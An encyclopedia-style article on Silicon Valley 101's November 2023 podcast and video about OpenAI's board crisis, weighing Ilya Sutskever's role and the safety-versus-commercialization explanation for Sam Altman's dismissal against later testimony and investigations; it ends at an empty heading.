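# Silicon Valley 101's November 2023 episodes on the OpenAI board crisis

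## The episodes and the five days they cover

硅谷101 (Silicon Valley 101) is a Chinese-language technology podcast and video channel. It published two pieces on the crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: a podcast episode on 22 November 2023 and a YouTube video on 23 November. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and the company announced his return late on 21 November.

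The podcast's title calls Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, a "swordholder", a term from Liu Cixin's science fiction for someone who alone can trigger a deterrent that would doom both sides. The title also describes a contest between two Silicon Valley forces. The video's title refers to OpenAI's odd structure, in which the directors of a nonprofit controlled a large commercial business and could dismiss its chief executive.

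### The show

The journalist 泓君 (Hongjun, or Jane in English) started the podcast, and 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* dates its first episode to 10 February 2020. The archive has since grown past 240 episodes. By April 2025 the podcast directory Pod Engine also listed 刘一鸣 (Liu Yiming) as a host. The directory reproduces the makers' description of the show as an in-depth interview programme about new technology, knowledge and ideas. The description opens with the "spiritual leaders" of Silicon Valley, who in the makers' view were never perfect and met with failure, betrayal and incomprehension. That interest gave the programme an obvious way into the OpenAI story, through the character of one of its leading figures.

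Judging by its subjects, the programme addresses Chinese speakers with a general interest in business and technology. In the five weeks around the crisis it covered the economics of Formula 1, cryptocurrency regulation, the sale of smart hardware abroad and the rivalry between two makers of weight-loss drugs. The OpenAI episode interrupted this schedule. It came out after an interval of only three days, while the intervals before and after that were twelve and fourteen days.

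The podcast and the video channel share a name and promote each other, but they publish their work under separate titles. For example, according to an English summary of E107, 硅谷101's *AI Explosion*, the hosts recommended AI tutorials on the Chinese video site Bilibili and included a video of their own about GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

E107 was also one of several pieces on OpenAI that Silicon Valley 101 made before the crisis. Its guest had worked at the company in its first years and described the founding members' wide range of research interests. The guest had worked there on Universe, a project to build a general agent that could play any game controlled with a mouse and keyboard. Long before ChatGPT, the show had also covered the language model GPT-3 in an episode that a later copy of 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* dates to 24 July 2020. The makers predicted then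 that the technology would have a deep influence for five to ten years or longer. In April 2023 the video channel published a history of OpenAI whose title mentioned both the conflicts of top investors and the idealism of technology magnates.

| Date | Form | Title | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | Podcast, episode 23 | 人工智能又一里程碑式突破,GPT-3红了 | Another milestone in AI: GPT-3 takes off |
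| 26 April 2023 | Video | OpenAI成长史:顶级资本的冲突与科技大佬们的理想主义 | How OpenAI grew up: the conflicts of top capital and the idealism of tech magnates |
| 22 November 2023 | Podcast, E131 | OpenAI动荡始末:两股硅谷势力的角逐与“执剑人”Ilya | The OpenAI turmoil from beginning to end: the contest of two Silicon Valley forces and "swordholder" Ilya |
| 23 November 2023 | Video | 聊聊OpenAI奇葩的架构以及董事会冲突 | Let's talk about OpenAI's bizarre structure and the board conflict |
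| 17 December 2023 | Podcast, E134 | OpenAI治理架构,以及非营利组织对抗微软的三大经典战役 | OpenAI's governance, and three classic battles of nonprofits against Microsoft |
| 4 June 2024 | Podcast, E153 | 聊聊被过度营销反噬的Sam Altman与OpenAI的深层危机 | Let's talk about Sam Altman, hurt by his own over-marketing, and OpenAI's deeper crisis |

The show returned to the subject twice. E134, released less than a month after the crisis, discussed how a nonprofit should choose its directors and offered Wikipedia's more open elections as a model. E153 followed in June 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, the group led by Sutskever and Jan Leike that worked on controlling AI much more capable than people.

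### The podcast episode and the video

E131 runs for one hour and one minute. 硅谷101's listing tags the episode with Sutskever, Altman, "OpenAI storm" (openai风波) and three Chinese names: 陶芳波 (Tao Fangbo), 周恒星 (Zhou Hengxing) and 陈茜 (Chen Qian). It does not give the professions of these three or separate hosts from guests. Tao has the same name as the chief executive of Mindverse, a start-up that builds digital characters and "digital twins" of its users, according to EqualOcean's *AI Company Mindverse Raises Hundreds of Mns of CNY*. If he is the same man, the conversation included someone who runs an AI company.

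Apart from its tags, the listing has one sentence of description and no transcript. In that sentence, the makers promise to look at OpenAI's long-accumulated conflicts from the point of view of Sutskever, "another" of the company's core figures, whom people regard as having played the most critical part in the upheaval. The makers report his decisive role as a common view, without asserting it themselves. They also do not name the two forces of the title, so it is unclear from the listing alone whether they meant factions inside OpenAI or movements in the wider industry. The title and description establish the episode's angle, but not which speaker argued what or how far the others agreed.

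Even less is available on the video, only a title and a date in the reference list of a university lecture. 胡琳 (Hu Lin) gave the lecture (胡, 2025) at the Sichuan University library on 24 September 2025. It covered the recent history of AI, from the 2012 auction of Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company to later departures from OpenAI. The reference list includes both the April and the November 2023 videos, next to a New York Times article and *The OpenAI Files*, a critical dossier that two watchdog groups published in 2025. By the Chinese convention for citing online material, the second date in each entry is the day the source was consulted, so 胡 looked at the November video the day after it appeared. One slide is headed 奇特的公司结构 ("peculiar company structure"), which is close to the video's subject.

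It is unclear whether the video reuses any of the podcast conversation. The two titles share only the company's name; one mentions a person and a contest, the other a legal structure and a boardroom. It is safer to treat them as separate pieces and not to credit the podcast's speakers with the video's argument.

### From the dismissal to the return

In California time, sixteen hours behind China's, the crisis ran from noon on Friday 17 November to late evening on Tuesday 21 November.

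世昕 (2023), in an article for the Chinese outlet 刺猬公社, reconstructed the evening before Altman was fired. Altman had spoken that day at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco, part of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings, and at seven o'clock he was talking about AI with a group of artists in an Oakland warehouse. Sutskever texted to ask him to join a video call at noon the next day. When Altman joined, the board was on the call, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) also describes the call.

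世昕 gives the vote as four to two, but says in the same account that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chairman of its board, neither attended the meeting nor knew of it. The board had six members, so the two were almost certainly Altman and Brockman, and the count reflects which side each member was on more than a vote in which all six took part.

OpenAI announced the dismissal that afternoon. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as board chair but remained president, a distinction that 胡 makes and 世昕 blurs. He then resigned. 胡 dates the resignation to 18 November, but according to the description of *OpenAI Co-Founder*, a long interview Brockman gave in 2026, he quit on the day of the firing. Time zones may explain the difference,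 because after 8 a.m. on Friday in California it is already Saturday in China.

On Saturday 18 November, Altman and Brockman began negotiating with the board over a return. By Brockman's later account, they also designed a back-up company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house that day. The negotiations moved to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday and broke down. The board then replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Investors also had reason to worry. Segan recalled in *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars* that the dismissal had put at risk a coming share sale that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars.

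Shortly before midnight on Sunday 19 November in California, Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 employees signed a letter calling on the directors to reinstate the two men and resign. Sutskever, who had delivered the news of the firing three days earlier, also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in it. Segan credits Shear with negotiating Altman's return within 72 hours of being appointed. OpenAI announced Altman's return and a reorganised board on the evening of Tuesday 21 November.

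胡's timeline omits Shear and starts earlier, on 14 November, with a letter in which several researchers reportedly warned the board that a project called Q* might threaten humanity. The press did not report the letter until 22 November, and its role in the firing is still disputed.

### What people knew by 22 and 23 November

The podcast episode is dated 22 November. OpenAI announced Altman's return in the early afternoon of that day, China time. The episode's title uses the word 始末, "from beginning to end", which suggests the crisis was over, so the makers probably knew the outcome when they published. The date doesn't show whether the speakers knew it when they recorded. The video is dated 23 November, which was after the announcement in every time zone.

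Both of the podcast's main ideas had been published before it came out. On 18 November, one day after the firing, Fortune gave Sutskever the central role in the headline of its profile, *Who is Ilya Sutskever, the man at the center of OpenAI* (2023). The same day, De Vynck and colleagues reported that some employees saw Altman's drive to make OpenAI the leading AI business as a betrayal of its mission. By 20 November, The Atlantic had published a long report by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. The programmer Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, read it as strong support for the theory that the firing grew out of a disagreement inside the company between speed to market and safety research.

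*The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), an essay written in Chinese on 19 November for the question-and-answer site Zhihu, divided the company into a business faction under Altman and a research faction under Sutskever. It described them as fighting over the supply of GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models run. According to the essay, Altman's side wanted the chips for ChatGPT and a store of customised chatbots, while Sutskever's side wanted them for safety research and for developing GPT-5 and AI agents. The essay introduces the dispute with "it is said", so it is much better evidence of what people were repeating that weekend than of what had happened inside OpenAI. This reading was at least three days old in Chinese when E131 took it up. As far as the title shows, E131's own contribution was the figure of the swordholder.

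Sutskever's motive was still unclear after both pieces had appeared. On 25 November, Fortune ran the headline *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Fuller accounts came much later. OpenAI released the findings of an outside investigation in March 2024, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, publicly described her reasons that May. Brockman's detailed version followed in 2026. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* presents it as the inside story of 72 hours that almost killed the company.

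### 宫斗, or palace intrigue

Much of the Chinese coverage called these events 宫斗 (gongdou), literally "palace struggle", after a popular genre of television drama set at the imperial court. In these dramas, consorts, eunuchs and ministers plot against one another for the ruler's favour. Alliances shift from one episode to the next, and the decisive moves are made in private. OpenAI's five days similarly included a sudden dismissal, a secret vote, two interim chief executives and a board member who helped remove Sam Altman and then changed sides.

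世昕 used the word in a heading, "72 hours of OpenAI 宫斗", and continued the imagery around it. The directors hold a "trial" of Altman, and 刀斧手, the axemen who hide in old Chinese stories until a guest sits down, stand behind the text message. In the Sichuan lecture, 胡 went further and divided OpenAI's later history into seasons, like a TV series. The first covers Altman's firing and return. In the second, the Superalignment team is thrown out, and in the third, which starts in August 2024, Murati and other senior figures leave one after another.

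Framing the crisis as 宫斗, or palace drama, makes a confusing sequence easy to follow, and it fits because a handful of people did decide nearly everything in private. But it also assumes a motive from the start. People in a palace drama scheme for position, so a director who acted out of sincere fear about the technology, or because the company's charter required it, looks naive or dishonest. The framing also reduces the legal structure to little more than background.

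The listing of E131 does not use the word. It refers to "turmoil" (动荡), "internal disorder" (内乱) and conflicts that had built up over a long time. These terms emphasize causes more than plots, though the episode still approaches those causes through one man.

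## Ilya Sutskever as "swordholder"

Sutskever was the only director who voted to remove Altman and then signed the employees' letter asking for his return. Of the four directors who opposed Altman, he was the only one who worked at OpenAI. He had joined soon after its founding, turning down an offer of $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

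Silicon Valley 101 called Sutskever a swordholder in the title of E131, but the episode listing does not explain the comparison. The title may mean only that one man's decision could bring OpenAI down. In Liu Cixin's novel *Death's End* (2010), however, the swordholder is an office with precise rules, and Sutskever's conduct matches some of them much better than others.

### The office in *Death's End*

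The novel is the last in the trilogy that began with *The Three-Body Problem*. Humanity faces the Trisolarans, an alien civilisation with far better technology. Luo Ji, a sociologist, has worked out why the universe seems so quiet. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may become dangerous quickly, so the safest policy is to destroy any other civilisation as soon as its location becomes known. Every civilisation therefore hides, and revealing a planet's position dooms it because another civilisation will eventually attack.

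Luo Ji uses this to threaten the Trisolarans. If they attack, he will broadcast the position of their home world, which would also expose Earth. The swordholder controls the switch for that broadcast. An attack could disable the transmitters within minutes, so one person has to be ready to decide at once.

Once an attack has begun, however, pressing the switch saves nobody. It takes revenge on the Trisolarans but also condemns everyone on Earth. A humane person would have good reason not to press it, and the enemy can predict this. Deterrence therefore depends on the enemy's estimate of the holder's character as much as on the equipment. Luo Ji convinces the Trisolarans that he would press the switch, and they leave Earth alone for more than half a century. Humanity then gives the role to Cheng Xin, an engineer admired for her compassion. The Trisolarans attack within minutes of the handover.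 She has time to press the switch but does not, and they occupy Earth. A distant human spaceship later makes the broadcast, and both worlds eventually perish.

### A threat that Altman did not know about

At OpenAI, the person under threat would be the chief executive, and the weapon would be the board's power to dismiss him. Using it would harm the company as well as him. The comparison fits to that extent, since the dismissal endangered the jobs of OpenAI's staff, its investors' money and its research, including the safety work that Sutskever led. The threat must also be credible, and a chief executive who returns five days after his dismissal has less reason to fear another.

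But a threat can deter only someone who knows about it, and Sutskever deliberately hid his memo about Altman from him. He explained why under oath on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. He sent the memo to the outside directors using a form of disappearing email. In the novel's terms, this was a surprise attack, because Altman had no warning that might have changed his behaviour.

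Luo Ji also knows what his switch will do, whereas Sutskever seems to have thought he was replacing a manager. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. In court on 11 May 2026, he added that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and at first did not know of Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and his colleagues, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When he saw the consequences, he tried to reverse them, which a swordholder cannot do after sending the broadcast.

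The employees' letter is in some ways a closer match for the swordholder. The signatories openly threatened to leave, at some risk to themselves, and the threat worked before they had to carry it out.

Sutskever had used a similar image himself when talking about Altman. He said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Karen Hao reported the remark in The Atlantic, and Fortune (2025) repeated it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In this image, the technology is the weapon, and the directors must decide who may hold it.

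### Four votes out of six

The vote count only partly supports the common view that Sutskever played the most critical part in the dismissal. The board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, Sutskever gave the three outsiders the fourth vote they needed for a majority. But each outsider's vote was just as necessary, and any one of them could have stopped the dismissal by refusing.

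Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the directors was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of departures had created that majority. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. The same four votes would not have been a majority on the nine-member board.

Sutskever stands out more for taking the initiative. In video testimony reported by Click2Houston (2026), Toner said one starting point for the decision was when Sutskever approached her to confide his concerns. By his own account, he had not often dealt with her or McCauley before then. He brought the outside directors both a vote and a senior insider's view of how Altman ran the company.

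Sutskever's part in Altman's return is harder to measure. After the board removed Altman and Brockman, the three outsiders held a majority of the four remaining seats, so his change of side on the Monday could not restore Altman by itself, though it did make the board's split public. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote that day, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he was also threatening to quit unless the board, on which he still sat, resigned. Farnam Street's summary of Brockman's 2026 interview, however, describes the post as the moment that "changed everything".

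### The 52-page memo

The best evidence of what Sutskever thought before the firing is the 52-page memo he wrote for the three outside directors. He wrote it after he told them his concerns and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

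Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, and so did several of the memo's claims. One claim was that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of his job there for similar behaviour. Murati told Sutskever this after hearing it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Sutskever also wrote, based on what Murati told him, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He did not check this with Brockman.

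Another section dealt with the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, thought of the matter. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it, though in 2023 he had believed he did know.

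OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not contacted the people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed Murati, and he now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo he had suggested that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they did.

These answers make the memo much weaker evidence of what Altman did. They matter less to the question of why Sutskever acted, because people can act sincerely on reports they haven't checked. Murati's reports may still have been accurate. In video testimony, she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Sutskever also knew of at least one episode firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the researcher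 who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

It is less clear how long Sutskever spent preparing. In the deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time". The deposition instead suggests a long period of doubt and conversation, with the screenshots for the memo collected only after the directors asked for them.

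### The Anthropic proposal and his reversal

Over the weekend after the firing, probably on Saturday, the remaining directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic would have taken over leadership of the combined company. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he does not know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her. She told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

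Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. When the lawyer asked why, he said only that he did not want it. His opposition is hard to explain if he was simply a member of a safety faction, since Anthropic presented itself as the more safety-minded company. He may have doubted that claim or disliked the idea of working under Dario Amodei. In the memo, he had returned to an old dispute in which Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those conditions were unfair and blamed Altman for not rejecting them.

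Sutskever and Toner were not long-standing allies either. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, which he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

They soon disagreed again. At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that moment was "definitely" no. In court in 2026, he said he had signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed,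 according to Fortune (2026). "I felt like I put my life into it," he said of OpenAI in testimony that WIRED quoted.

Personal loyalty may have played a part too. Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with Sutskever at the office to reconsider, and he had officiated at the couple's wedding. Money is another possible reason, though he denied having worried about his shares that weekend. He told the court in 2026 that they were worth about 7 billion dollars, and he had said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both facts give him an interest in the company's survival, which if anything makes him less likely to invent accusations against Altman, who runs it.

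He did not withdraw those accusations when he changed sides. He later criticized how the board had acted, telling the court that his colleagues had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice.

### Competing accounts of his motive

Many people in 2023 assumed that Sutskever had acted out of fear of the technology, and he had given them some reason to. That year he told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, because he expected governments to want it so badly that its makers would need protection (Fortune, 2025, citing Hao's book *Empire of AI*). The story shows how seriously he took the danger, but not that any particular danger led him to act in November. He had been considering Altman's removal for a year and waiting for the votes, which fits poorly with Musk's suggestion at the time that something must have scared him.

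Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saw more ordinary causes. In an email to colleagues two days after the firing, he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over a variety of issues, according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). His explanation included competition for GPUs inside OpenAI. The Pachocki episode, which comes from Sutskever's own memo, lends some support to the view that he was losing influence at work. But Scott was writing from outside OpenAI during the crisis, and he offered only Microsoft's "best understanding" of what had happened. Microsoft also had a very large investment to protect.

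Brockman knew Sutskever far better, and said at the trial that the two had been "joined at the hip". But the other directors had kept Brockman out of their discussions, and he was the subject of a critical memo. He also holds about $30 billion in OpenAI shares. According to Farnam Street's description, his 2026 interview follows the crisis from Altman's side. The interview is therefore useful evidence of how the reversal looked to the people it helped, but much weaker evidence of why Sutskever had wanted Altman gone.

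Distrust of Altman is Sutskever's best-supported motive, because he put it in writing before the firing and repeated it under oath in 2025 and 2026. This motive is compatible with a concern for safety. In court he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted the creation of safe AGI among those goals. On this account, he believed that executives could not manage a dangerous technology if their chief executive gave them false information, so he did not need to object to a particular product or experiment.

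## Safety against commercialization as the cause

The second explanation in E131's title is a contest between two Silicon Valley forces, but 硅谷101's listing doesn't name them. Two pairings were common that week. One was between people at OpenAI who put AI safety first and those who put products and revenue first. The other was industry-wide, between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them fear a catastrophe from AI, while effective accelerationists want the technology to advance as fast as possible. The phrase "Silicon Valley forces" fits the industry-wide quarrel slightly better, but according to its description, the episode explains OpenAI's own conflicts.

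Many writers treated the split between safety and commercialization as the same as the split between effective altruists and accelerationists. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes a popular story in which altruists loyal to the nonprofit's safety mission faced accelerationist employees excited by ChatGPT's commercial potential. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts a version in which Altman leaned towards acceleration, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were close to the altruists. That version leaves out Adam D'Angelo, who cast the fourth vote against Altman and ran a commercial internet company.

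The two-camp explanation depends on three premises: OpenAI contained two groups with different aims, those groups came into conflict over particular decisions, and that conflict caused the dismissal. The third premise could be false even if the first two are true.

### Two groups at OpenAI

The best evidence for a distinct safety group is the Superalignment team, which one member called the "notkilleveryoneism" team. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and promised to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Sutskever and Leike planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the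 problem. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a figure also given in 胡's slides for the Sichuan University Library (2025).

The boundary of this group is harder to define. In the 19 November Zhihu essay *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI*, Bojie Li attributed the development of GPT-5 to Sutskever's faction. ViniWang, writing the same week for the Chinese outlet GenAI新世界, attributed it to Altman, who wanted more money from Microsoft to build the model. In that account, Sutskever put stopping AI from getting out of control ahead of building the next GPT.

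Murati is also hard to assign to either side. According to *OpenAI* (2023), a Chinese blog post of 19 November, she joined Sutskever in a surprise move against the company's new products. But she ran the product side herself, and the board's announcement of the dismissal said she already led research, product and safety (OpenAI, 2023). Although the directors also praised her experience in AI governance, she was an odd choice as interim chief executive if their main aim was to rein in the people selling products.

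The staff did not split over safety and commercialization either. Even Leike publicly called on the board to resign, and ViniWang said 95% of employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The signatures are a poor guide to what employees thought about safety, because the staff stood to lose a valuable share sale and the company they worked for. But so many signatures make it unlikely that a large safety faction was willing to back the directors publicly.

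### The developer conference and the supply of chips

Altman presented the company's new products at its developer conference on 6 November, eleven days before his dismissal. Customers would be able to build their own versions of ChatGPT and offer them to the public through a GPT Store, which would share revenue with them. Demand rose so quickly that Altman soon paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT. This supports Li's claim that computing power was scarce, though it does not show that the shortage affected safety research.

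Several Chinese writers thought the store had turned a disagreement into a crisis. Li called it the spark. ViniWang described a "dispute between two lines" (两种路线之争), a phrase that recalls factional struggles in Communist Party history, and thought the plan to share revenue had made it worse. Much of the support for the view that the store caused the crisis came from a screenshot of an anonymous Reddit post. The poster, who claimed to know the situation, wrote that engineers feared a rush to market without enough safety review and that the store had crossed a line. Finance Association, a Chinese financial news service, described the crisis more broadly as a clash between believers in the market and effective altruists.

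The blogger of 19 November had believed a day earlier that the power of capital had driven Altman out, but now thought an "anti-capital force" was the most likely culprit. The blogger admitted to having perhaps preferred the first explanation because of its tragic undertones. So the two-camp reading was common in Chinese before E131 appeared, but it had spread largely through rumour and inference.

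Li's account gives Microsoft a separate interest, so it does not fit a division into two camps very well. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to supply models that it could package into its own products. A store run by OpenAI would reach customers directly and weaken Microsoft's position. On this view, the GPT Store put Altman at odds with OpenAI's largest investor as well as its chief scientist, Sutskever. Li's evidence of an open quarrel between Altman and Sutskever was also thin. It was that Sutskever had not reposted any of OpenAI's messages on Twitter since early October, even those about the conference.

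By the time of the conference, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for about a year, so the store could have been at most a last provocation for him.

### The reasons the directors gave

The directors wrote in their announcement of 17 November that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They mentioned no product, release or safety incident, but they restated OpenAI's mission and their duty to preserve the principles of its Charter, which gave some support to readers who suspected a safety motive.

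The next day, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled that motive out in a memo to staff, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He wrote that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Lightcap had spoken to the directors several times by then, but he was not one of them, and he needed to calm the company. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, soon wrote publicly that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

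Both denials were public before E131 came out, but they did little to displace the popular theory. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) reported the memo and wrote in the next sentence that "one leading theory" was that the board had feared Altman was making money from AI too quickly.

The reorganised board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate in December 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman. It rules out, as causes, concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The finding on the pace of development most directly contradicts the two-camp explanation.

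WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The company also stood to benefit from a finding that its products had not alarmed its directors. But part of the summary is inconvenient for Altman. WilmerHale judged that the board's 17 November announcement, which mainly cited his lack of candour, accurately gave the directors' reasons. This establishes what the directors believed, but not whether they were right.

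In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. As examples, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he presented himself as an independent director. She also said that he had several times given them false information about the company's formal safety processes, and that after she published the article Sutskever thought too kind to Anthropic, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Taylor replied by pointing to the WilmerHale findings.

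Only one of the four examples is directly about safety, and it concerns what Altman told the board about the safety procedures. Toner did not say the directors had wanted to stop a particular product. She had reasons to defend the decision, since she lost her seat over it, but her later testimony in Musk's lawsuit was consistent with the interview. According to CBS News, she told the court in 2026 that there had been "no one single cause". She described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight.

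Other witnesses described similar behaviour. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and said the board was hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati complained that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

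Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that these three and Sutskever had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", Bloomberg reported.

The four witnesses were not fully independent. Three of them had voted for the dismissal, and the fourth, Murati, had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo. An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had been honest with his board.

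### How distrust and safety were connected

Two sides in a dispute over safety policy can have the same facts and still disagree about what to do, such as whether to delay the GPT Store. The chief executive can end that dispute by changing the decision. A loss of trust is harder to repair, because directors who doubt what he tells them cannot be sure that he has made the change, or that they knew the facts before. The directors' statements, the WilmerHale summary and the trial testimony all describe this kind of distrust.

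But the directors had a particular reason to worry about being misled. The outside directors depended on OpenAI's managers to tell them what the company was building and how carefully. According to the New Yorker article quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit on the premise that AI might be the most dangerous invention in history, and its board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. A board with that duty might reasonably dismiss a chief executive for evasions that the directors of an ordinary software company would tolerate.

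In court, McCauley described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the commercial business at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". By her account, the directors expected more powerful systems and doubted that Altman would tell them the truth about those systems, so their concern did not depend on objecting to any existing product.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation adds to this case. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and obtained memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. They described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of the article, reports that Sutskever's memos accused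 Altman of deceiving colleagues and directors about internal safety protocols. Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had. However, the reporters found no single decisive piece of evidence against Altman, and Sutskever later admitted that he had not checked some of his claims.

The WilmerHale summary is compatible with much of this. A false statement about a safety review can destroy a director's trust even if the product is safe, and lawyers could reasonably classify it as a matter of trust. Commercial pressure may have damaged trust in a similar way, because a board that learns of ChatGPT's release from Twitter has no chance to object to the timing. Toner's complaint about the start-up fund, however, concerns an ordinary conflict of interest and has little to do with AI safety.

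The third premise therefore fails in the form popular in November 2023. No director has testified that the board removed Altman to slow down products or to stop the GPT Store. It is still plausible that fear of what the technology might become made the directors less willing to keep a chief executive they distrusted.

### E153 and the end of the Superalignment team

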